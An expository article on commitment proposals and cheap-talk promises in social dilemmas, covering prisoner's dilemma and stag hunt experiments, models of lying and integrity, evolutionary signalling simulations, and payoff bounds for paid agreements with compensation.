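# Commitment proposals in social dilemmas and whether a promise to cooperate can be believed

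## Social dilemmas, commitment proposals and the points at which a player can lie

A commitment proposal is an offer made before a game for the players to bind themselves to cooperate. Game theorists study such offers in social dilemmas, games where each player does better by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. Biologists, economists and computer scientists use the same games to study how cooperation can arise among self-interested individuals.

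Two strangers meet once and choose at the same time whether to do each other a favour. Each favour lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 4. Both gain 3 if both help, and neither gains anything if neither helps. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other gains 4. Before they choose, one of them could propose that they both agree to help. The other could accept or refuse, and after an acceptance each would still have to decide whether to help.

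### Three games

Without the proposal, the strangers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Its four payoffs are traditionally called the temptation T for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S for cooperating with a defector. The table gives the payoffs of the player who chooses the row.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
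|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = −1 |
| Player defects | T = 4 | P = 0 |

Any game with T > R > P > S has this structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that a player gets more by defecting whatever the partner does: 4 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates, and 0 rather than −1 if the partner defects. Two players who both defect get 0 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation devised the game around 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. John Nash objected that a long series is a different game from a single round, since players can respond to a defection in later rounds. Most models of commitment proposals therefore assume that players meet only once, so the threat of later retaliation cannot encourage cooperation.

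The strangers' version is a donation game, a prisoner's dilemma that needs only two numbers: the cost c of cooperating and the benefit b that it gives the partner, with b greater than c. Then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Defecting always saves exactly c, whatever the partner does. (The name is not quite settled. *Words are not Wind* (2023), a model of public promises and reputation, contrasts the donation game with the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at once.)

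The standard model for larger groups is the public goods game. Each of N players can contribute an amount c to a pool, which is multiplied by r and shared equally among all N players, including those who gave nothing. A contributor gets back r/N of each unit they put in, so the game is a social dilemma when r is between 1 and N. With five players, c = 1 and r = 3, everyone earns 2 if all contribute and 0 if nobody does. A player who defects while the other four contribute earns 2.4, and a player who contributes alone loses 0.4.

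### Propose, accept, act

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that the dilemma would be solved if one player could commit to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other player would then get 3 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Two people who act at the same moment seldom have a way to tie one's action to the other's, but they can talk first and perhaps attach a penalty to breaking the deal.

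*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) models a commitment proposal as three decisions. A player first decides whether to propose an agreement, which costs something to arrange. The responder then accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect, and a responder who defects owes the proposer compensation. If the responder refuses, they don't play and both get nothing. A strategy specifies what a player does at each decision, and the population contains five strategies.

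| Strategy | Proposes? | When offered an agreement | In the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMP (proposer) | Yes | Accepts | Cooperates under an agreement, otherwise does not play |
| C (cooperator) | No | Accepts | Always cooperates |
| D (defector) | No | Refuses | Always defects |
| FAKE (fake committer) | No | Accepts | Always defects |
| FREE (agreement free-rider) | No | Accepts | Cooperates under an agreement, otherwise defects |

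FREE tells no lie. Such a player keeps every agreement and merely leaves the trouble and expense of arranging it to somebody else.

Other models structure the sequence differently, which matters when comparing results. In *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (2020), the players go on to play the game even after a refusal. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) has no proposer. Both players decide independently whether to join a non-binding commitment, which forms only if both join. Each then cooperates, defects or leaves. A strategy specifies whether to join, which of the three actions to take if the commitment forms, and which to take if it does not, so there are 18 strategies. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) reduces the first stage to a free signal of cooperation,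 which a player sends or withholds, and has eight strategies.

### Lies, second thoughts and refusals

A player can lie at two points in the sequence. A responder can accept an agreement and then defect, as FAKE does, or a proposer can ask for an agreement and then defect on it. *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (Capraro, Perc and Vilone, 2019) mentions the second possibility when describing this literature. The five-strategy model leaves out lying proposers on the ground that they always do worse than one of the strategies already in it. That is plausible when the proposer pays to set up the deal and whoever breaks it pays a heavy penalty. It fails when a false proposal costs nothing, because the proposal may coax a FREE player, who would otherwise have defected, into cooperating.

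Not every broken promise is a lie. Philosophers have no universally accepted definition of lying (*The Definition of Lying and Deception*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), but *Lying by Promising* (Marsili 2016) offers a workable one for promises, under which a promise is a lie if the speaker, when making it, intends not to keep it or believes that she will not. Marsili tested this definition on 166 Americans, each of whom read one short story about a character called Coco who makes a promise. When Coco neither intended nor expected to keep it, 95% said he had lied. When he promised not to drink and did not intend to abstain, but thought he probably would, 90% said he had lied. When he promised to repair a car and meant to try, but thought he would almost certainly fail, 73% did. The stories never revealed whether Coco kept his promise, so the readers were judging his state of mind when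 he made it.

In a donation game, cooperating is entirely in the player's power, so inability hardly ever explains a broken promise. Usually the player either planned to defect when she promised or changed her mind later. A responder may accept in good faith, reconsider the payoffs of 4 for defecting and 3 for cooperating, and defect, breaking her promise without having lied. An experimenter who records only the agreement and the action cannot tell her from a fake committer. The rate of lies can also exceed the rate of broken promises, because someone who promised falsely may relent and cooperate.

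The evolutionary models avoid this difficulty by leaving out changes of mind. In *The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation* (Han, Pereira and Santos, 2012), a bluffer is a player who from the start does not intend to fulfil commitments, and nobody defects by mistake. Han (2022) acknowledges in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* that his group's models of intention do not cover changes of intention, because players can switch strategy only at the end of a generation. So FAKE players are liars in the strict sense, but people who break their word in an experiment may have intended to keep it when they gave it.

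Distrust can affect the responder's decision to accept a proposal. In the example of the strangers, suppose that refusing means no game and a payoff of 0, and that a broken promise brings no compensation. A responder who intends to keep the agreement, and who thinks the proposer will keep it with probability p, expects 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1. She should accept if p is above one quarter or, in general, above c/b, the cost of a favour divided by its benefit. She therefore needs less trust to accept when the favour is worth more relative to its cost. This is a special case of the optional prisoner's dilemma, in which players may sit the game out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if sitting out has a higher payoff than mutual defection, a rational player takes part only if she expects her opponent to cooperate.

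A responder who intends to defect has an expected payoff of 4p, which is never below 0, so without compensation he has no reason to refuse. In the model of Han and colleagues, D players refuse because they would owe compensation if they accepted. A proposer therefore cannot tell from a refusal alone whether the responder is an honest player who doubts him or a defector who wants to avoid liability.

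A player can also accept a proposal while expecting betrayal. If the compensation is larger than c, a responder who is owed it can still cooperate, since a breach would leave her ahead. Without compensation, a player who accepts but expects betrayal will want to defect to avoid a payoff of −1. By Marsili's definition, her acceptance is then a lie, even if she tells it out of fear rather than greed. If both players reason this way, both lie and neither is deceived. Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, allows for such cases because lying depends only on the accepted meaning of a message, while deception depends on how the audience interprets it, so either can occur without the other. Capraro and colleagues modelled the reverse combination with a game about reporting a die roll, in which some players send true messages but do not believe the ones they receive. The researchers compare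 this to telling the truth while expecting that nobody will believe it.

### How an evolutionary model works

Most of the theory of commitment proposals assumes a population, often of 100 players, each with a fixed strategy, rather than players who calculate probabilities of this sort. The players meet in pairs, and each player's average payoff measures her success. From time to time one player compares herself with another and may copy the other's strategy. In the 2012 model of Han and colleagues, the probability of copying is 1 / (1 + e^(−βg)), where g is how much more the other player earns and β is the strength of imitation. At β = 0 players copy at random. With a payoff gap of 1, the chance of copying the better earner is 52% at β = 0.1 and 73% at β = 1. The model is designed so that players sometimes copy someone who earns less, because real imitation is noisy.

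Imitation alone ends with everyone using the same strategy, so the model also lets a player very occasionally switch to a random strategy. If these mutations are rare enough, each mutant strategy either takes over the whole population or dies out before another appears, so the population never contains more than two strategies at once. The probability that a single mutant's strategy takes over is its fixation probability. The benchmark is 1/N, here 1%, which is the fixation probability if payoffs make no difference.

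In the donation game with b = 4 and c = 1, for example, a defector in a population of 100 always earns about 1.04 more than a cooperator. He avoids the cost of 1, and he gains a little more because he has one more cooperator to meet than any cooperator has. At β = 0.1, a single defector among cooperators takes over with a probability of about 10%, ten times the benchmark, while a single cooperator among defectors takes over about once in 300,000 attempts. Without some further mechanism, such a population spends practically all its time defecting.

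These models use the fixation probabilities for every pair of strategies to compute their main output, the share of time that the population spends in each uniform state. In one example with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, a low cost of proposing and high compensation, Han and colleagues found that the population spent 77% of its time as proposers who keep their agreements, 19% as plain defectors, and 2% each as unconditional cooperators and fake committers. The whole population nearly always uses one strategy and occasionally switches to another, so these percentages are shares of time, not of players at any given moment. The example did not include FREE players, which the 2013 model added.

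One shortcut for predicting whether a strategy will do well is to check whether it is evolutionarily stable, meaning that rare mutants cannot profit against it. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* uses a strict version of this test, in which the strategy must earn more against itself than any other strategy earns against it. In the donation game, defection passes because a defector earns 0 against defectors, while a cooperator earns −1. Cooperation fails because a defector earns 4 against cooperators, who earn only 3 against each other.

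More than one strategy is often stable. Suppose that players of a strategy A earn 3 when they meet each other and lose 1 when they meet a defector, perhaps because they have wasted effort on a deal that fell through, while defectors earn 0 against everyone. A lone defector among A players earns 0 instead of 3, and a lone A player among defectors earns −1 instead of 0, so both strategies are stable. A strategy is risk-dominant over another if it earns more on average when half the population plays each. *Evolutionary games on multilayer networks* describes the risk-dominant strategy as the best choice for a player who knows nothing about what the opponent will do. Here A averages (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and defection averages 0, so A is risk-dominant. If the loss rises from 1 to 4, A's average falls to −0.5 and defection becomes risk-dominant, even though both strategies are still stable and a population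 of A players is still much better off.

In evolutionary models with large populations, a single mutant playing the risk-dominant strategy is more likely to take over a population playing the other strategy than the reverse. This is why much of the theory concerns how low the cost of a proposal must be and how large the compensation must be, since both affect the average payoffs that determine which strategy is risk-dominant.

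### Keeping a promise and believing one

Khan (2025), in *A commitment account of norm externalisation*, defines a commitment as a signal, sent before play, that raises both the sender's relative payoff for doing what she announced and the receiver's expectation that she will do it. A signal can have one effect without the other. The sender may have good reason to keep her word but face a partner who doubts it, or she may be trusted even though the signal gives her no added reason to keep her word.

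Han and colleagues adopt the evolutionary psychiatrist Randolph Nesse's four reasons to expect someone to fulfil a commitment: incentives in the situation itself, enforcement by third parties, a pledge of reputation, and emotion. Incentives and outside enforcement change what the player stands to gain. Reputation and emotion, on this account, leave the player free to renege, and the partner has to judge how strongly they influence this particular person. Whether the players are simulated strategies, people or AI agents, any commitment proposal therefore raises the questions of when players keep a promise to cooperate and when their partners believe it.

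## Theory: promises that cost nothing to make or break

The simplest commitment proposal consists of words alone. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and leave the payoffs unchanged. A promise to help is cheap talk when the speaker faces no penalty for breaking it and the players will never meet again. Theory gives two reasons to expect such a promise to fail in a social dilemma. The listener may learn nothing from it, and even if she believes it, she may still do better by defecting.

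### Why everyone would promise

Suppose that, of the two strangers, the listener will help if she believes the speaker's promise to help, and won't otherwise. The speaker then gains 4 from being believed, whether he intends to help (3 instead of −1) or to defect (4 instead of 0), so he promises either way. If 30% of all speakers intend to help, then 30% of those who promise intend to help, and the listener learns nothing from the promise.

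In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and only then. They illustrate this with Sally, who knows her own ability, and Rayco, a company that must give her either a demanding job or an undemanding one. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to misreport her ability, and Rayco can believe her. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it regardless, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

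There is a middle ground, which Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, were the first to analyse. Suppose that Sally's ability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that she would like Rayco to overestimate it by 0.1. Rayco can't take exact figures at face value, because Sally would inflate them. But suppose she says only "low", for anything below 0.3, or "high", for anything above it. Rayco then estimates her ability at the midpoint of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. If her ability is exactly 0.3, she would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both. With less ability she prefers "low", and with more she prefers "high", so she has no reason to lie. The vaguer language works because the available exaggeration is too large to be tempting. If she wanted Rayco to overestimate her by 0.25 or more, even this would break down and she could convey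 nothing. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in the original proof and corrected them, but the theorem stands.)

The same reasoning can't make a promise to cooperate credible. Sally's wish to exaggerate has a limit, and what she wants Rayco to believe depends on her true ability. But in a donation game, every speaker gains b from the partner's favour, whether or not he intends to cooperate himself, so honest and dishonest speakers have the same reason to promise.

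Besides incentives, another possible obstacle is that listeners may ignore all messages. Farrell and Rabin point out that this is always consistent with equilibrium, because if nobody listens, speakers may as well babble, and if speakers babble, nobody has a reason to listen. They find this absurd as a prediction when the speaker has no motive to lie. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker wants them to believe it. That second step creates the difficulty with a promise to cooperate.

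### Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

So far, the listener has been willing to help anyone she believed. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, a self-interested listener would defect even if she had proof that the speaker was sincere, because when she is certain that he will help, she gets 4 by defecting and 3 by helping.

Farrell and Rabin's second test for messages about plans is whether a message is self-committing, meaning that the speaker has an incentive to do what he said if the listener believes him. "I will cooperate" fails this test as well, since the speaker does better by defecting whatever the listener believes. A defector has a reason to lie only if some listeners respond to promises, and a purely self-interested listener will defect anyway. A promise that is free to make and break therefore doesn't change what two purely self-interested players do.

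By contrast, in the stag hunt two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each decide whether to hunt stag, which takes both of them, or rabbits, which either can catch alone. Artemis's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If Artemis expects Calliope to hunt stag, she wants to hunt stag too, because that gives her a payoff of 9 rather than 8. The message "I will hunt stag" is therefore self-committing, and a hunter who believes it has good reason to hunt stag as well. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate is not self-committing, and believing it gives the other player no good reason to cooperate.

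Believing such a promise is still hard to justify. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), the game theorist Robert Aumann noticed that Artemis would want Calliope to hunt stag even if Artemis planned to hunt rabbits, because she would then have the rabbits to herself and get 8 rather than 7. Artemis would promise to hunt stag either way, so he concluded that an agreement to do so gives no information about what the hunters will do. Calliope also risks a lot by trusting Artemis, so she should hunt stag only if she thinks the chance that Artemis will do so is at least 7/8.

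Farrell and Rabin accept the logic of Aumann's objection but suspect that talk would help the hunters a good deal anyway. Farrell had earlier suggested that the objection's force depends on whether a player chooses her action or her message first. If she chooses her action first, the objection is compelling. If she speaks first, she may reason that the other player will believe her and that she should therefore keep her word.

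*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) tested this with 252 people in Barcelona, most of them students. In each round, one member of a pair marked on a form which action she intended to take, and then both chose. In three versions of the stag hunt, 95% of senders announced the cooperative action. After that announcement, 94% of senders and 94% of receivers cooperated. Both players cooperated in 86% of all pairs, compared with 13% to 21% without messages. But when senders had to choose their action before writing the message, the results were much closer to those without messages, as Farrell's suggestion implies.

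Charness ran a prisoner's dilemma with the same forms. Senders announced cooperation 79% of the time, but only about one in ten then cooperated, and receivers cooperated about as rarely. So marking a form was not what made people keep their word in the stag hunt, where, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, keeping it paid.

Aumann's objection also has some experimental support. Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, let both players send messages. According to Charness's account of an earlier version of their work, players announced the cooperative action 81% of the time but took it only 42% of the time. Without messages, they took it 19% of the time. When both had announced it, they followed through only half the time. They followed through 96% of the time in a similar game where a player who hunts rabbits gets the same whatever the partner does, and so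 has nothing to gain by lying. Duffy and Feltovich (2002), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, found that messages helped more than seeing the partner's previous action in games where theory implies that messages should be credible, and less in games where it implies that they should not.

### Listeners who have a use for the truth

Some listeners in a prisoner's dilemma respond to what they believe about their partner. Farrell and Rabin note that people playing for moderate stakes often behave as if each wanted to cooperate provided that the other did. Suppose the listener in the strangers' game feels bad about exploiting a helper, which lowers her payoff by 2. She then gets 2 for defecting against a helper and 3 for helping one, so the game is a stag hunt for her. If p is the probability that the speaker will help, she expects 4p − 1 from helping and 2p from defecting, and should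 help if p is at least one half.

The order of moves can have a similar effect without any such feeling. Suppose the listener has to act first and the speaker promises to return her favour. Her choice is then the same as that of an honest responder who can refuse to play, so even a wholly selfish listener should help if p is above one quarter. (If she moves second and can see what he did, she doesn't need his promise.)

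In all these cases, a defector gains if the listener trusts him, so he will promise to cooperate, and his promise will sound like anyone else's. Promises become more believable only if at least some players have a reason not to break them, such as a conscience or having to compensate the partner.

### Players who dislike lying

In *Lying, Integrity, and Cooperation*, Minkler and Miceli (2002) assume that a player who promises to cooperate and then defects loses integrity, which lowers her payoff by x. Each player's x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, θ. Players know this range but not each other's x. They meet in random pairs, and each either promises to cooperate or stays silent. Either can then walk away, which gives both the payoff of mutual defection. Otherwise they play a prisoner's dilemma once. A player who lies loses x even if her partner lied too, because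 Minkler and Miceli follow the philosopher Sissela Bok in holding that another person's lie does not generally justify one's own.

Their numerical example has payoffs of T = 6, R = 5, P = 2 and S = 0. Suppose both players have promised to cooperate, and one thinks the other will do so with probability p. Her expected payoff is 5p if she cooperates and 6p + 2(1 − p) − x, or 4p + 2 − x, if she defects. She therefore cooperates if x is at least 2 − p.

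A player whose x is below 1 defects even if she is sure that her partner will cooperate, and one whose x is above 2 cooperates even if she is sure that her partner will defect. Between 1 and 2, her choice depends on how much she trusts her partner. In equilibrium, p equals the share of players who actually cooperate. With θ = 3, this means p = 1 − (2 − p)/3, so p is one half. Players with x above 1.5 keep their promises, and the rest lie.

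Everyone gains from promising in this equilibrium. Players who keep their word expect 2.5 and liars expect 4 − x, which is never less than 2.5, while silence and mutual defection would bring only 2. But the equilibrium requires enough integrity in the population. If θ were below 8/3, fewer than 40% of players would keep a promise, so cooperating would bring less than 2 and honest players would rather stay silent. Minkler and Miceli find that in this case nobody promises and everyone defects. Above 8/3, cooperation rises with θ, reaching two thirds at θ = 4.

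These promises give only limited information. A player who has promised cooperates half the time, while a silent player would certainly defect, and a partner who had promised would walk away from her. But nobody stays silent in equilibrium, so a promise doesn't help anyone tell an honest partner from a liar. It raises cooperation by giving the speaker a reason to cooperate.

Promises can distinguish players who plan to cooperate from those who plan to defect only if some of the defectors prefer to stay silent. In the example, a defector would prefer silence only if x, which measures how much she minds lying, were above 2. But players with x above 1.5 keep their promises, so the ones who plan to defect mind lying too little to be deterred from promising.

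Minkler and Miceli also looked at a second round, in which players meet new partners whose past behavior they know. Players who kept their first promise walk away from known liars. If they can't, some of them defect, while some former liars cooperate with partners who have proved honest.

The model takes the distribution of integrity as given. Experiments are needed to test whether people dislike lying this much, and it is unclear how such a dislike would survive competition. Not counting the dislike of lying, liars in the numerical example earn 4 on average and players who keep their word earn 2.5. If players copied whoever earned more, as they do in evolutionary models, honesty would decline until promising was no longer worthwhile.

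### Lies about a die roll

Capraro and colleagues modeled lying among players who have no scruples and copy those who succeed. The players lie about a die roll rather than a promise. A sender rolls a die in private and reports a number, which may be false. A receiver who believes the report repeats that number, and one who disbelieves it picks one of the other five at random. Both players get 0 if the receiver's number is correct; otherwise the sender gets s and the receiver gets r.

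| | Receiver believes | Receiver disbelieves |
|---|---|---|
| Sender tells the truth | 0, 0 | s, r |
| Sender lies | s, r | 4s/5, 4r/5 |

The last cell contains fractions because a receiver who rejects a false report still picks the right number one time in five.

The lie closest to a false promise helps the sender (s is positive) and hurts the receiver (r is negative). Senders do better by lying if receivers believe them, which gives receivers a reason to disbelieve. But once receivers disbelieve, senders do better by telling the truth, because a receiver who disbelieves a true report is certain to be wrong. No pure strategy is stable, and in the only equilibrium senders lie and receivers disbelieve, each with probability 5/6.

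In simulations of 500 players, most senders lied and most receivers disbelieved the reports, but the proportions varied with the payoffs instead of settling at 5/6. When r was −0.5, receivers almost never believed a report, and the share of liars rose from about 90% towards 100% as the sender's gain grew. But when that gain was tiny, around 0.01, nearly everyone lied as a sender and, oddly, believed as a receiver.

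The outcome depends heavily on the details of the model. In *When Less is More*, Vieira and Fontanari (2025) replaced the die with a coin, so that rejecting a false report always reveals the truth, and made each player permanently a sender or a receiver. Lying and belief rise and fall in endless cycles in an infinitely large population, but in a finite one chance soon ends the cycles, leaving all senders with one strategy and all receivers with one strategy. Widespread lying met by widespread disbelief is only one of the four possible outcomes. The role with less at stake is more likely to come out ahead, because players with more at stake copy successful peers faster and tend to settle on a strategy first, which the slower group can then exploit.

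These results don't predict how commitment proposals will work, because a player who promises to cooperate can make the promise true by cooperating, while a sender can't change how the die fell. Also, a selfish sender has a reason to become truthful when nobody believes reports about the die, but a defector has no reason to start keeping his promises when nobody believes them, since he would lose c each time.

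### Free signals in evolving populations

In *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, Song, Shen and Han (2025) applied evolutionary theory to promises. Two players each send a free signal of cooperation or stay silent, and then play a donation game. A strategy specifies whether to signal, what to do if the partner signals and what to do if the partner is silent. This allows eight strategies, of which they studied four. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2026), by a larger team that includes all three, covers all eight.

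| Strategy | Signals? | If partner signals | If partner is silent | In the 2025 model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC (unconditional cooperator) | Yes | Cooperates | Cooperates | Yes |
| ACD (conditional cooperator) | Yes | Cooperates | Defects | Yes |
| ADC | Yes | Defects | Cooperates | No |
| ADD (false signaller) | Yes | Defects | Defects | Yes |
| NCC | No | Cooperates | Cooperates | No |
| NCD | No | Cooperates | Defects | No |
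| NDC (suspicious cooperator) | No | Defects | Cooperates | No |
| NDD (plain defector) | No | Defects | Defects | Yes |

In both models, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. A player who cooperates with a defector loses c/(b − c), the dilemma strength, and the defector gets that much more than the 1 from mutual cooperation. The dilemma strength is one third in the strangers' game, and 0.2 if a favour is worth six times its cost. All strategies except ACC and NDD have a reasoning cost, γ, deducted from their payoffs, because the researchers assume that using them takes thought.

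In a well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the signals do little good. Conditional cooperators earn 1 − γ from each other and give nothing to plain defectors. At a dilemma strength of 0.2, a false signaller earns 1.2 − γ from each conditional cooperator. False signallers spread because they earn 0.2 more than conditional cooperators do against either of these two types. Once there is nobody left to fool, plain defectors do better than false signallers because they save γ. In the four-strategy model, strong imitation leads to false signallers when γ is 0 and to plain defectors when it is 0.1. Cooperators survive only if imitation is weak, mostly because payoffs then have little effect on what players copy.

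The outcome changes on a square grid of 40,000 players, where each plays with and copies only the four nearest neighbours. A conditional cooperator alone among defectors loses γ, but a cluster of them earns 1 − γ from each contact within the cluster and can expand. Unconditional cooperators then replace them, because they cooperate just as well without losing γ. Plain defectors invade the unconditional cooperators, and conditional cooperators can then invade the defectors. Different parts of the grid are at different stages of this cycle, so cooperation never dies out.

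False signallers can disrupt the cycle by taking over from conditional cooperators. In the eight-strategy model at a dilemma strength of 0.2, this happens when γ is between about 0.08 and 0.2. The population then cycles from conditional cooperators to false signallers to plain defectors and back, and cooperation survives only in clusters of conditional cooperators. At a γ of 0.02, seven strategies coexist and cooperation is more common. The upper end of the range is approximate, because in the simulation at 0.18, γ is already too high for false signallers to survive and cooperation is widespread. Above 0.25, reasoning reduces payoffs so much that the conditional strategies disappear and plain defectors take over.

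That collapse is good evidence that the signals matter, because the lattice alone can't sustain cooperation at this dilemma strength. The lattice can sustain it at a strength of 0.02, where clusters of unconditional cooperators survive even when raising γ to 0.15 eliminates the conditional strategies.

However, it isn't obvious why a false signaller should have to think harder than an unconditional cooperator, since she defects whatever her partner does. Applying the reasoning cost γ to her in effect adds a small penalty for lying. In the four-strategy model at a dilemma strength of 0.2, false signallers dominate even on the lattice when that penalty is zero.

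### Suspicious cooperators and the choice of strategies

In 2025, Song and colleagues expected that adding the other four strategies would complicate the dynamics without changing their main result. They were partly right, as free signals still fail in well-mixed populations and work only on the lattice. But with all eight strategies, high cooperation on the lattice extends to a dilemma strength of about 0.3, whereas with four it fades quickly beyond 0.15.

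Much of the difference comes from the suspicious cooperator, a player who never signals, defects against anyone who does, and cooperates with anyone who stays silent. At a dilemma strength of 0.02 and a γ of 0.06, this strategy is part of a cycle that sustains cooperation. Suspicious cooperators invade unconditional cooperators, plain defectors invade suspicious cooperators, conditional cooperators invade plain defectors, and unconditional cooperators replace conditional ones.

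In the first of these invasions, a single suspicious cooperator surrounded by unconditional cooperators gets 0.96 from each of four neighbours, or 3.84 in all. Each neighbour has three good partners and one bad one and gets only 2.98, so the neighbours start to copy her. As her strategy spreads, two of its users sometimes meet, and then both stay silent and cooperate. This can keep cooperation going for a while longer in areas that unconditional cooperators would otherwise have lost directly to plain defectors.

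Conditional cooperators signal and cooperate only with others who signal, while suspicious cooperators stay silent and cooperate only with others who stay silent. In the model, the two strategies differ in what a defector loses by imitating them. To exploit conditional cooperators, a defector has to signal, which makes her a false signaller and reduces her payoff by γ. A plain defector can exploit suspicious cooperators without this loss because she is already silent.

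Farrell and Rabin would presumably object that people who share a language don't use it this way. They make a similar point about Sally, who could in theory say "low" to mean "high" as long as Rayco understood the code. Simulated players share no language, so a signal's meaning depends only on how the surviving strategies use it. Suspicious cooperation is therefore more plausible in a model of evolving signals than in a model of people who promise help in plain English.

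The choice of strategies affects a model's results because how well a strategy does depends on which other strategies are present. When suspicious cooperators are added, they compete with unconditional cooperators and can be exploited by plain defectors, and a cycle appears that was impossible with only four strategies. Leaving a strategy out can also make cooperation look safer than it is. For example, a model of free promises would have no false signallers if it left out lying proposers, as the five-strategy model of paid proposals does.

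## Theory: two players, a paid proposal and compensation for a broken promise

Free promises fail in the donation game largely because a player loses nothing by breaking one. In a 2013 model by Han and colleagues, a player who accepts an agreement and then defects owes the partner compensation, δ. Setting up such an agreement takes time or money, and the proposer bears this arrangement cost, ε. The researchers asked how low ε and how high δ must be for players who propose agreements and keep them to do well in an evolving population.

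Suppose the two strangers from the earlier example play with b = 4 and c = 1, and that arranging an agreement costs 1 (ε = 1) and breaking it costs 2 (δ = 2).

### The payoff matrix

The table covers the model's five strategies: proposers (COMP), unconditional cooperators (C), plain defectors (D), fake committers (FAKE) and agreement free-riders (FREE). It gives the row player's payoff against the column player, first as a formula and then for the example.

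| | COMP | C | D | FAKE | FREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMP | b − c − ε/2 = 2.5 | b − c − ε = 2 | 0 | δ − c − ε = 0 | b − c − ε = 2 |
| C | b − c = 3 | b − c = 3 | −c = −1 | −c = −1 | −c = −1 |
| D | 0 | b = 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FAKE | b − δ = 2 | b = 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FREE | b − c = 3 | b = 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two COMP players meet, only one has to arrange the agreement. Each is equally likely to do so, so each pays ε/2 on average. When a COMP player meets a D player, there is no agreement, no game and no cost. FAKE and FREE players act differently from D players only when they meet a proposer. In games among these three types, everyone defects and earns nothing.

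A COMP player who meets a fake committer loses 1 by cooperating and 1 by arranging the deal, then collects 2 in compensation, so she breaks even. The fake committer gains 4 from the favour and hands over 2, which leaves him with 2. He would have earned 3 by keeping his word.

### Which rival sets which bound

Han and colleagues worked out when COMP is risk-dominant over each defecting strategy, meaning that COMP earns more when the population is split evenly between the two.

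Plain defectors are the easiest opponents for COMP to beat. COMP players earn b − c − ε/2 from each other and nothing from defectors, who earn nothing from anyone. COMP therefore does better as long as ε is below 2(b − c), which is 6 in the example.

FREE players are harder to beat, because they cooperate with proposers and never pay for it. In a population split evenly between the two, a COMP player earns b − c in every encounter. She pays ε/2 when she meets her own kind and ε when she meets FREE, or 3ε/4 on average. A FREE player earns b − c from proposers and nothing from other FREE players, so he averages (b − c)/2. COMP is ahead if

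b − c − 3ε/4 > (b − c)/2, or ε < 2(b − c)/3.

In the example this bound is 2. With ε = 1, COMP averages 2.25 and FREE 1.5.

Against FAKE, the size of the benefit turns out not to matter. Both types receive b in half of their encounters, namely those with a COMP player, so b cancels. The COMP player also pays c every time and 3ε/4 on average, and she collects δ from the half of her partners who cheat. The fake committer pays δ in half of his encounters. COMP is ahead if

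δ/2 − c − 3ε/4 > −δ/2, or δ > c + 3ε/4.

This bound is 1.75 in the example. With δ = 2, COMP averages 1.25 and FAKE averages 1, so COMP's lead over FAKE is much narrower than its lead over FREE.

FREE players therefore determine the upper limit on the arrangement cost, and fake committers determine the lower limit on the compensation. Han and colleagues also give a rougher version of the two conditions, in which ε must be below b − c and δ above c + ε. If ε is above b − c, a proposer loses by arranging a deal even with someone who keeps it, unless the partner is also a proposer and may pay instead. If δ is below c + ε, she loses whenever a partner breaks the deal.

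The earlier model that Han and colleagues published in 2012 gives the same upper limit on ε under different assumptions. It has no FREE players, but a proposer pays ε even if the responder refuses. A COMP player who meets a plain defector then loses ε instead of breaking even, and the condition for beating D becomes b − c − 3ε/2 > 0, which is again ε < 2(b − c)/3. The researchers also derived a stricter condition, under which a lone proposer in a large population of defectors takes over more often than she would by chance. This requires ε to be below 2(b − c)/5, or 1.2 in the example, and δ to be above c + 5ε/6, or about 1.83. The example meets both requirements, but by a smaller margin.

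### Risk dominance without stability

Neither bound makes a population of COMP proposers evolutionarily stable against FREE. COMP players earn 2.5 from each other, while a FREE player among them earns 3 because he doesn't pay a share of the arrangement cost. FREE has this advantage for any ε above zero.

FREE is not stable against COMP either. In a population of FREE players everyone defects and earns 0, while a lone proposer earns 2 against each of them. Each type earns more than the other when it is rare, so the two can coexist. In the example they balance at 80% COMP and 20% FREE, where both average 2.4. Proposers are the majority in such a mixture exactly when the condition ε < 2(b − c)/3 holds.

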